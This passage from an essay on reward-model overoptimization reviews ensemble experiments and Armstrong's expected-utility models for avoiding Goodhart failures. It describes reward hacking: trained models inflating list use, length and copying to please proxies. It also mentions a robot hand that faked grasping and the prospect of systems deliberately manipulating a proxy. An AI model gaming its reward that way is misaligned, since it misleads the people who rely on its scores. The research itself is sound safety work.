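independent judges. In another of their tests, four judges were worth only about 1.5 independent ones, which implies a ρ of about 0.56. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges is worth only 1.8.

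Correlation between the judges' errors limits how far averaging can postpone overoptimization. For errors without heavy tails, Afrin and Shihab prove that the mean overstates the chosen answer's value by at most √(2v · ln n), aside from any error shared by all answers to the prompt, where v measures the spread of the mean's error. Choosing from 1,024 answers instead of 32 doubles ln n, so v would have to halve to keep the bound the same. At a correlation of 0.56, going from five judges to infinitely many reduces v by only about 14%.

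Averaging does not remove an error that all the judges share, and neither the mean score nor the amount of disagreement can reveal it. For example, if every judge gives long answers an extra point, the scores are exactly what they would be if long answers really were one point better. Detecting the error requires outside evidence about quality.

Other recent work replaces the single reward model with an explicit probability distribution. According to the survey *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (2026), Bayesian reward models learn a posterior distribution over a network's weights, whereas ordinary training produces one setting. This is closer to a value posterior than five random seeds are. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (Duan, Rong et al., 2026) builds scores from a few non-negative factors to keep the model from learning to reward length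 or style, and reports much less overoptimization than with strong alternatives. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) infers a distribution over rewards from a few demonstrations.

Researchers often use these distributions to optimize cautiously rather than to take a plain average. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) describes best-of-n sampling that subtracts a multiple of the reward model's estimated uncertainty from its score. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) lists several earlier methods that also optimize a lower bound on the reward. The successes of these methods are evidence for penalizing uncertainty, which an agent maximizing the mixture utility does not do.

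### The 2023 experiments

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) was the first systematic study of ensembles for this purpose, and it kept the two ideas separate. It used a gold model with 7 billion parameters and proxies with 7 million, 44 million and 1.3 billion. Each ensemble had five proxies, trained on the same data with different random seeds. Human annotators often disagree in about a quarter of cases or more, so Coste and colleagues ran the experiments once with correct labels and once with 25% of the labels reversed.

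#### The plain mean

With correct labels, best-of-n sampling against the mean of five 44-million-parameter proxies reached a final gold score up to about 30% higher than single proxies did on average, and didn't overoptimize even at n = 12,500. With 25% of labels wrong, the advantage grew to as much as 75%, but averaging didn't prevent the gold score from peaking and then falling.

The mean did worse under reinforcement learning. With noisy labels and the smallest proxies, answers from the language model trained on the mean beat those from models trained on a single proxy 50.8% of the time, with a standard deviation of 3.4 points, which is no better than chance. With the largest proxies, the figure was 56.2%.

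Coste and colleagues also tracked how much the five proxies disagreed about the language model's answers. With noisy labels, the variance of the proxies' scores grew about 2.5 times while the language model trained on their mean. This suggests that the language model was finding answers that one or two proxies scored far too high, since a single very high score can raise the mean even if the other four are accurate.

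Adding members had limited value. Going from three to four noticeably improved the results, but a fifth made little difference.

#### Worst-case and penalized scores

Coste and colleagues also tried two cautious rules, the lowest score in the ensemble and the mean minus a multiple of the variance. Neither led to overoptimization under best-of-n, with or without noisy labels. Both still led to some overoptimization under reinforcement learning, but a small penalty on KL divergence was enough to stop it. A single proxy needed a penalty 20 times as large, which reduced performance considerably.

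The table gives the share of comparisons that each kind of ensemble won against single proxies when 25% of the labels were wrong.

| Optimization method | Proxy size | Plain mean | Mean minus variance penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-12,500 | 7 million | 57.7% | 61.3% |
| Best-of-12,500 | 44 million | 57.8% | 58.2% |
| Best-of-12,500 | 1.3 billion | 72.3% | 73.8% |
| Reinforcement learning | 7 million | 50.8% | 59.0% |
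| Reinforcement learning | 1.3 billion | 56.2% | 63.1% |

The penalty adds little under best-of-n but seven or eight points under reinforcement learning, where the language model can move much further from where it started. The paper's main claim, that ensembles practically eliminate overoptimization, is about these cautious rules, so it should not count as evidence for maximizing an average.

#### Members that differ more

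Coste's five proxies all started from the same pretrained network. Eisenstein and colleagues tested whether ensembles would do better if their members were also pretrained separately. They pretrained five networks from scratch at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters) and fine-tuned each network five times on real human preferences, which gave them 25 reward models per task and size. They then compared ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning with ensembles whose members also differed in pretraining. A larger reward model judged the results.

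The reward models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data, but they favored different outputs under optimization. When two of the largest models each scored the same 16 summaries, they gave the top score to the same summary 57% of the time if they shared pretraining and 40% if they didn't.

More varied ensembles gave better results. With the largest reward models and best-of-64 sampling on summaries, a single model won 85.3% of comparisons with the language model's unoptimized output, the mean of five separately fine-tuned models won 87.3%, and the mean of five separately pretrained models won 90.0%. Taking the mean was usually the best or nearly the best way to combine scores. The cautious rules did slightly better only with the smaller models on summaries, so their advantage in Coste's experiments may depend on noisy proxies.

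Reinforcement learning went further and showed the limits of averaging. The table shows the larger model's score for the summaries when Eisenstein and colleagues cut the KL divergence penalty from 0.03 to 0.01, which let the language model optimize its reward more strongly.

| Reward used in training | 220 million parameters | 770 million | 3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | −0.46 → −1.78 | 1.51 → 1.43 | 1.59 → 1.73 |
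| Mean, different fine-tuning | −0.46 → −1.31 | 1.66 → 1.56 | 2.09 → 2.36 |
| Mean, different pretraining | −0.34 → −0.82 | 1.85 → 2.04 | 2.00 → 2.37 |

With the smallest reward models, harder optimization lowered quality in every case, though quality fell less for the ensembles. With the middle size, it lowered quality for the single model and for the ensemble with shared pretraining, but raised it for the more varied ensemble. With the largest, quality was still rising in every case. Averaging thus delayed the point at which quality began to fall and made the fall smaller, which fits Demski's view that a better average withstands more optimization before it fails.

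### Errors that all members share

Eisenstein and colleagues then looked for failures that even the more varied ensembles didn't prevent. They compared the answers of language models trained on the mean with the human preference data, and found several large shifts:

- About half of the dialogue assistant's answers became lists. In the preference data, only about 8% of answers were lists, and people preferred them no more often than they rejected them.
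- Summaries of online posts doubled in length. People had preferred summaries that were only slightly longer.
- The same summaries copied passages from the original that were twice as long.
- When the reward was factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, since a summary that says little contains few errors.

The individual members showed the same tendencies, so averaging had nothing to cancel, as in the overheated house.

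Pretraining several networks takes a lot of compute, and *UMM-RM* (2025) describes attempts to avoid this by giving one shared network several output layers, fine-tuning small add-on modules, or averaging the networks' parameters. In *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024), a reward model with three output layers did better than a single model under reinforcement learning, as measured by a gold model with 6.7 billion parameters. But output layers on one network share all its earlier layers, and Eisenstein's comparison suggests that they will share many errors too. Averaging parameters produces one new reward model. Because a network's score is not a linear function of its parameters, the new model's score need not equal the mixture utility of the originals.

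### How far the results reach

Every one of these experiments measures averaging at a particular optimization pressure. For best-of-n, the KL formula puts them on one scale.

| Experiment | Largest n | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Afrin and Shihab, ensembles | 32 | 2.5 |
| Eisenstein and colleagues, ensembles | 64 | 3.2 |
| Coste and colleagues, ensembles | 12,500 | 8.4 |
| Gao and colleagues, single proxies | 60,000 | 10.0 |

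Reaching a KL divergence of 20 with best-of-n would require choosing from about 1.3 billion answers to each prompt. Best-of-n also chooses only among the original model's samples, so it can't find strange answers that the model would almost never produce. Even the strongest best-of-n test of the plain mean therefore searches only near ordinary behaviour. Reinforcement learning can move much further from the original model, but Gao and colleagues found that it uses far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, so KL figures for the two methods aren't comparable.

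Longer training does not necessarily apply more optimization pressure either. Coste and colleagues extended some reinforcement learning runs from 3,000 steps to 10,000, found that the ensembles' performance stayed stable, and suggested that it would remain so however far one optimized. But these runs included a penalty on KL divergence from the initial model, which limits how far the language model can move however long it trains. The stability is good evidence about ensembles combined with such a penalty, but weak evidence about an agent that optimizes without one.

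A more capable system might also behave in ways that these curves don't predict. Gao and colleagues didn't expect their models to be able to manipulate a proxy deliberately. They advised caution in extrapolating their formulas, which may break down once systems can do this.

Another limit is that the gold model is itself a reward model, and so the kind of function that the proxies can approximate. This makes something close to realizability likely from the start, but nothing guarantees it for human values. If the gold model and the proxies all overrate confident answers, the gold score will keep rising while people get worse answers, and the experiment will look like a success. Gao and colleagues call the gap between the labels and what people want the main limitation of their work. They mention a robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it was grasping a ball.

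The choice of stand-in can decide the result. Afrin and Shihab compared two held-out reward models from different families, either of which could have served as the measure of quality. The rank correlation between their scores was 0.42 on maths problems but −0.21 on open-ended prompts, where answers that one model rated higher tended to be rated lower by the other. A noisy stand-in can also make an ensemble look worse than it is, because when it scores a good answer too low by chance, all the judges appear to have overrated that answer. A second stand-in with independent errors would separate this noise from real shared overrating, but models trained on similar data rarely have independent errors. Checking against exact answers, as in the maths test, avoids the problem, but only works for questions where people already agree on what a right answer is.

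## Putting knowledge of overoptimization into the prior

The researchers who trained language models against reward models expected quality to fall once the optimization went far enough, but the scores they optimized did not reflect that expectation. Armstrong thinks such expectations belong in the goal itself. In *The reverse Goodhart problem*, he argues that anyone who fears strong optimization already knows something specific about what people value. If designers can put that knowledge into the value hypotheses, an agent that averages over them has the same reasons to be careful as the designers.

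### Five known variables and a thousand others

In *Using expected utility for Good(hart)*, Armstrong gives an agent a budget of 1,000 units to invest in 1,005 variables. Investing x units in a variable gives it the value √x. People care about 105 of the variables. The agent knows which five of these are, and that the other 100 are among the remaining 1,000 variables, so each of the 1,000 has a 10% chance of mattering.

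An agent that maximizes the mean of the five known variables invests 200 units in each, which brings them to √200 ≈ 14.1, and leaves the rest at zero. The mean of the 105 variables that people care about is then 5 × 14.1 / 105 ≈ 0.67.

Suppose instead that the goal is the mean of all 105, whichever they are. The mixture utility is

(sum of √x over the known variables + 0.1 × sum of √x over the others) / 105.

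At the best split, the last unit adds the same amount wherever it goes, so 1/√x for a known variable must equal 0.1/√x for any other. Each known variable therefore gets 100 times as much investment as each of the others, about 67 units compared with 0.67. The known variables reach 8.2 and the others 0.82. The mean of the 105 that matter is 1.17, whichever 100 of the others matter.

Armstrong thinks people also know that losing any one of the things they value would be very bad, so he makes the goal the value of the lowest of the 105 variables. If the agent left one of the unknown variables at zero, it would run a 10% risk of getting nothing, and would free up only one unit to spread over the other 1,004. It therefore invests 0.995 units in each variable, and all of them end up close to 1.

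This is a useful test of Demski's worry about hypotheses with little weight. There are about 6 × 10¹³⁹ ways to pick 100 variables from 1,000, and each is a separate value hypothesis, so the true one has a minute probability. By Demski's one-half threshold, the agent might ignore it completely. An agent that knew the true hypothesis would put 9.5 units into each of the 105 variables and bring them to 3.09. The agent that doesn't know it still achieves 38% of that under the mean and 32% under the minimum. Optimizing for the other hypotheses also helps the true one, because any two hypotheses share the five known variables and, on average, ten of the others.

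How the goal combines the variables matters as much as which variables are listed. If people cared only about the highest of the 105, the agent could put all 1,000 units into one known variable and reach 31.6, the best possible result, and ignoring the other variables would do no harm. The comments on *The reverse Goodhart problem* mention a similar case, in which the true utility is the maximum of several variables and tends to rise with most simple proxies. Fearing hard optimization roughly amounts to believing that human values are closer to a minimum than to a maximum.

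#### Stiff variables

Armstrong then makes between 1 and 99 of the 1,000 variables "stiff", meaning they need 40 times as much investment to reach the same value. With 99 stiff variables, the three goals lead to these values.

| What the agent maximizes | Each known variable | Each ordinary other | Each stiff variable | Mean of the 105 | Lowest of the 105 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of the five known | 14.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.67 | 0 |
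| Expected mean of the 105 | 8.4 | 0.84 | 0.02 | 1.13 | 0.02 |
| Expected minimum of the 105 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

An agent that maximizes the expected mean allocates almost nothing to the 99 stiff variables, although it is practically certain that people care about some of them. An agent that maximizes the expected minimum allocates 814 of its 1,000 units to them. Armstrong prefers the second, and writes that it "does not feel Goodharty at all". But if he is wrong about human values and people would have been content with the mean, the second agent gives them 60% less of it.

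He reports that an agent maximizing the expected minimum puts little into the stiff variables when there are few of them, in case none of them matters, and treats all variables alike once about 40 are stiff. With a cost factor of 40, it would treat them alike even if only one were stiff, because bringing that variable up to the level of the other 1,004 takes much less investment than raising those 1,004 any further. The pattern he reports does appear if a given investment produces a fortieth of the value, so that a stiff variable needs 1,600 times as much investment. With ten such variables, there is a 65% chance that at least one matters, and the agent brings them to about 12% of the level of the rest. With 40, the chance is almost 99%, and the agent keeps all the variables level.

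### Valuable, necessary and dangerous variables

Three years later, in *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart*, Armstrong sorted the variables by what happens when an agent neglects them:

- Valuable variables are worth having roughly in proportion to their amount.
- Necessary variables, such as the existence of conscious minds, have to be above zero for the valuable ones to count at all.
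- Dangerous variables, such as suffering, are disastrous if they go far below zero.

Each class has a list of candidates. Only some of them really belong, and the agent doesn't know which. A value hypothesis names the real members of each class and scores an outcome as

(sum of the real valuable variables) × (1 if every real necessary variable is above zero, otherwise 0) − (sum of e^(−v) over the real dangerous variables v).

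Armstrong then averages over all possible selections. A candidate is real with probability q, the number of real members of its class divided by the number of candidates. In the average, a valuable candidate contributes q times its amount. If one necessary candidate falls to zero, the whole valuable part shrinks by the fraction q. A dangerous candidate v subtracts q · e^(−v).

To keep v between a and b, designers can list both v − a and b − v as dangerous. In the heated house, they might think there is a 1% chance that "25 minus the temperature" is a dangerous variable. Heating the house to 40 degrees would then lose 0.01 × e¹⁵, about 33,000 points, and gain only 15. The agent stops at about 29.6 degrees, where the expected loss from further heating starts to exceed the gain. When the dissenting hypothesis subtracted only nine points per degree, a weight of 1% had no effect. But if the designers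 thought the chance was one in a million, the agent would go on to 38.8 degrees, so even an exponential penalty gives little protection when they consider the hypothesis absurd.

The score jumps from 0 to 1 as soon as a necessary variable is above zero, so the agent has no reason to keep the variable above the smallest positive amount. Armstrong partly fixes this in a footnote, where he suggests a score that rises gradually from 0 to 1 as the variable does. Designers must then decide how much of a necessary thing is enough to count as 1.

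### Cheap mistakes and ruinous ones

Armstrong uses the model to work out where designers don't need to be careful. He says wrong counts usually do little harm, because they only multiply parts of the utility by a constant.

If a necessary candidate has a 10% chance of being real, the agent should give it up only for a gain of more than 11% in the valuable variables. If the designers instead put the chance at 5%, the agent will give it up for a gain of 5.3%. At worst, it then takes a 10% risk of losing everything for a gain of 5.3%, which lowers expected utility by about 5%.

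For the dangerous class, suppose the agent gains 5 points for each unit by which it lowers a candidate that has a 10% chance of being real. It stops at −3.9, where the expected penalty grows as fast as the gain. If the designers mistakenly set the probability at 5%, the agent stops at −4.6 instead. It gains 3.5 more points but incurs 5 more points of expected penalty, a net loss of 1.5 points.

If the designers instead leave out the dangerous candidate and it can fall to −20, the agent lowers it to −20 to gain 100 points, at an expected penalty of about 49 million. If they leave out a necessary variable, the agent will give it up for any gain and reduce the true utility to zero. Armstrong adds that misclassifying a variable has the same effect. If designers list conscious minds as one valuable thing among ten, the agent will trade them away for enough of the other nine.

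Even with the right classes and counts, the agent can still take large gambles. Suppose 20 variables each have an independent 10% chance of being necessary, and giving up any one of them raises the valuable variables by 12%. Each sacrifice raises expected value, because 0.9 × 1.12 is slightly more than 1. The agent therefore makes all 20 and ends with 9.6 times as much of the valuable variables, but with an 88% chance that at least one sacrificed variable was necessary and none of it counts. This gamble is correct only if 9.6 times as much is 9.6 times as good. Few people would agree that it is, and designers who don't must also give the valuable variables diminishing returns.

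### Turning a reason for caution into a better mixture

The worst-case rule maximizes the lowest score that any hypothesis gives. In the 1,005-variable model, by contrast, each hypothesis defines value as the lowest of several variables, and the agent still averages over hypotheses. If a single stiff variable needs 1,600 times the investment and has a 10% chance of mattering, an averaging agent leaves it at 0.07 and keeps the rest at 0.99, for an expected minimum of 0.90. An agent that follows the worst-case rule keeps everything at 0.62, giving up almost a third of the expected value to protect one variable that probably doesn't matter.

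Armstrong's own example is more extreme, with a trillion trillion candidates for the necessary class, of which only one is real. The worst-case rule forbids the agent to let any of them fall below zero, whatever it could gain. If one is already below zero, the valuable variables count for nothing under the worst hypothesis, so the agent would sacrifice nearly all of them, with no limit on the value lost, for the slightest chance of bringing that candidate back up.

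Armstrong grants that someone may have good grounds for the cautious rule, such as a theorem that bounds how badly it can fail, but he argues that those grounds are themselves information. A designer who says that the average has some problem can ask how bad the problem is and what would be worth giving up to avoid it. The answers change the hypotheses or their weights. Maximizing the improved average can then trade the danger off against other things, which maximizing a minimum can't do. Armstrong calls the argument "not fully proven".

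*Take Goodhart Seriously* argues that nobody can locate in advance the point at which optimizing a general-purpose AI system starts to do harm, and that optimization therefore needs a principled limit. On Armstrong's view, this calls for a probability distribution over the breaking point. Suppose that each step of optimization brings 1 point, and that passing the breaking point destroys all the gains and leaves a total of −50. If the breaking point is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100 steps, the best plan is to stop after 25, with an expected gain of 6.25 points. The designers' beliefs about the breaking point thus lead the agent to limit its own optimization.

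But the limit is only as good as those beliefs. If designers think the breaking point could be anywhere up to 200, the agent will stop after 75 steps. If the true range ends at 100, the expected result is a loss of 18.75 points. To claim that nobody can locate the breaking point is to claim that nobody has good grounds for choosing between these two ranges.

Demski gave a different reason for doubt in the comments on *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*. Some useful corrections concern the agent's own scores, and these aren't easy to express as hypotheses about what is valuable. In his example, options that score above 0.99 are worth only about 0.5. Suppose designers add a hypothesis that assigns 0.5 to any option the agent scores above 0.99 and otherwise agrees with the old mixture, and they give it a weight of 10%. Take an option that the old mixture scores at 1. If its new score is above 0.99,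 the added hypothesis values it at 0.5, so the new score is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95, which is a contradiction. If its new score is not above 0.99, the added hypothesis values it at 1, so the new score is 1, which is also a contradiction.

Designers can avoid the circularity by correcting only the old scores. But the new mixture may have its own biases, which would need another correction, and so on. A calibrated learner doesn't have to write down any of these corrections as a hypothesis. Armstrong's argument is therefore stronger when the reason for caution is about the world or people than when it is about the agent's own errors.

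He also notes that people may be too clever for their own good when they try to write down all their real preferences, in which case the cruder worst-case rule would be safer. Ideally the AI system would know this and allow for it, but he concedes that programming it to correct for people's biases about their own biases may also be too clever. He still thinks averaging would probably be safer overall, because the worst-case rule has definite failures and designers can copy most of its advantages into the mixture.

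### Knowing only that the proxy fails

The examples so far assume that designers know a lot. In *All I know is Goodhart*, Armstrong asked what an agent could do with a single fact. In his nail factory, where P counts pieces of metal, T counts nails and W = T − P is the error, the agent knows only that the plan with the highest proxy score, m, is worse for people than some default plan, d. This means T(d) > T(m), or

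W(d) − W(m) > P(m) − P(d).

The right-hand side is positive, so if some error W satisfies the condition, the opposite error −W cannot. An agent that gave equal probability to every error and its opposite must now rule out at least half of them. The rest no longer cancel, so the agent stops simply maximizing the proxy. Armstrong notes that the condition gets stricter as the agent gets more powerful. If the default is 100 pieces, the error for m must be at least 100 points worse than the error for d when the factory can make at most 200 pieces, and at least 999,900 points worse when it can make a million.

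A commenter objected that the agent would just find a different plan that scores nearly as high on the proxy and is just as bad. Suppose the factory now makes 100 nails, and the agent thinks a million pieces of metal are equally likely to be worth nothing or two million points. The fact rules out the two million, so the agent gives up that plan. It then considers making 999,999 pieces of a slightly different shape. If it sees no connection between the errors of the two plans, the new plan is still worth 999,999 points on average, and the agent goes ahead. It would keep making 100 nails only if it were more than 99.995% sure that the new plan is worthless too.

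The commenter argued that the fact is useful only to the extent that one plan's error is evidence about the errors of others, and that there is little such evidence if any error function is possible. The commenter tentatively suggested assuming that every plan that does too well on the proxy is worse than the default, but this may only be a complicated way of describing an agent that stops at a good-enough score. If the designers say that anything above 10,000 pieces is too much, the agent makes 10,000 pieces, and its safety depends entirely on how well they chose that number.

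The reply was that a single bit of information can't accomplish much, and Armstrong had already acknowledged that finding a good utility function would need other information. By comparison, specifying which 100 of the 1,000 variables matter takes about 464 bits.

Knowing the form of the true utility may not be enough either. Another commenter imagined someone whose true utility is x + 2y, where x + y can't exceed 20. She has only ever seen y at 10, so she doesn't realize that it matters, and she maximizes x. She starts at x = 2, with a true utility of 22. Raising x is harmless until x = 10, where her true utility is 30. After that y has to fall, and at x = 20 her true utility is 20, lower than at the start. Even if someone tells her that her proxy omits exactly one linear term and that the limit is on a simple sum, she still can't tell where to stop. She should stop at 10 if the missing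 variable has a larger weight than x, and continue to 20 if it has a smaller one.

According to Marklund and colleagues, their capable agent would need an astronomical number of bits of information about the true reward to avoid a catastrophe. Limiting the agent's capabilities can help no matter how few bits the designers supply, so it might prevent a catastrophe where no practical amount of knowledge in the prior would.

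### What designers have to be able to state

All of these models start from a list of variables, and how much harm a gap in it does depends on the shape of the goal. Suppose the list of 1,000 lacks 100 variables at random. If people care about the mean of the things that matter to them, the agent loses only about 3% of what it would have achieved. If they care about the minimum, it gets nothing, because at least one of the missing variables almost certainly matters. Yet believing that people care about the minimum is what makes the agent careful about everything on the list. Armstrong suggests in *Using expected utility for Good(hart)* that designers generate candidates with a process that examines human minds to estimate which variables matter and where to look for more. He calls this a possible challenge, and the model doesn't show that such a process would find every variable that matters.

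His variables can also only go up, and he wondered what to do with one that people might want either high or low. Equally probable linear hypotheses would cancel, as they did for the pears. In the three-class model, designers can instead treat the variable as dangerous in both directions, with a penalty of e^(−v) under one hypothesis and e^v under the other. If the two are equally probable, the average penalty is lowest at v = 0, so the agent leaves the variable near its present level. If the agent is 90% sure that only low values are bad, it raises the variable by just 1.1. Designers don't need to know which direction is good, only that extremes in the wrong direction are terrible and that the present level is acceptable.

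The large number of hypotheses doesn't necessarily make the calculation hard, although one commenter thought the approach would fail because no agent could take all the variables into account. To maximize the expected mean, an agent needs only the probability that each variable matters, so it works with 1,005 numbers instead of 10¹³⁹ selections. The expected minimum is nearly as easy to calculate if every selection is equally probable. The expected minimum becomes hard to calculate when whether one variable matters depends on many others, and human values may well be like that.

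Another difficulty is that priors favouring simple functions might, as Armstrong thought, give too little probability to the function people really want. If a prior halves a function's probability for every additional bit needed to describe it, each function that names a particular 100 variables is less probable than the five-variable proxy by a factor of 2⁴⁶⁴, because it needs about 464 more bits. But there are about 2⁴⁶⁴ such functions, so together they have about as much weight as the proxy. An agent that averages over hypotheses takes this combined weight into account, whereas one that acts on the most probable hypothesis uses only the proxy. If the prior instead divides the probability by four for each bit, the group's combined weight is only about 10⁻¹⁴⁰ of the proxy's, and even the averaging agent behaves as if its prior left out the other variables.

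Commenters also asked about things that the 1,005-variable model leaves out. One mentioned that variables affect each other, as when producing more energy means strip-mining a forest, and Armstrong replied that the shared budget captures some of this. He accepted that the model doesn't handle hostile agents or changing human values. Another commenter pointed out that optimization can change how the known variables relate to what people want. Armstrong replied that designers who expect this can include it in the utility, and the agent will then optimize more conservatively. This is his general strategy, and it works for any problem that someone expects.

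People also make mistakes about what they know, some of which do little harm. If 300 of the 1,000 variables matter, rather than the 100 the designers believe, an agent that maximizes the expected mean achieves about 7% less than it could have, and one that maximizes the expected minimum loses nothing, because it would have invested evenly anyway. Armstrong hopes that an agent could correct for people's habitual overconfidence. In *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, Demski says this idea reminds him of calibration. Such a correction would cover only mistakes that people have made before and later noticed.

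Objections that no one can yet put into numbers are harder to deal with. Armstrong's example is coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal that an AI system should do what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer. He would like to add his criticisms of the proposal to it as uncertainty, but he doesn't know how to turn them into a utility function. He is also sure that others would find more problems if they had enough time and a reason to look. He concludes that the system would need a process that searches for likely human objections and incorporates them automatically, but he says it isn't clear that this would work.
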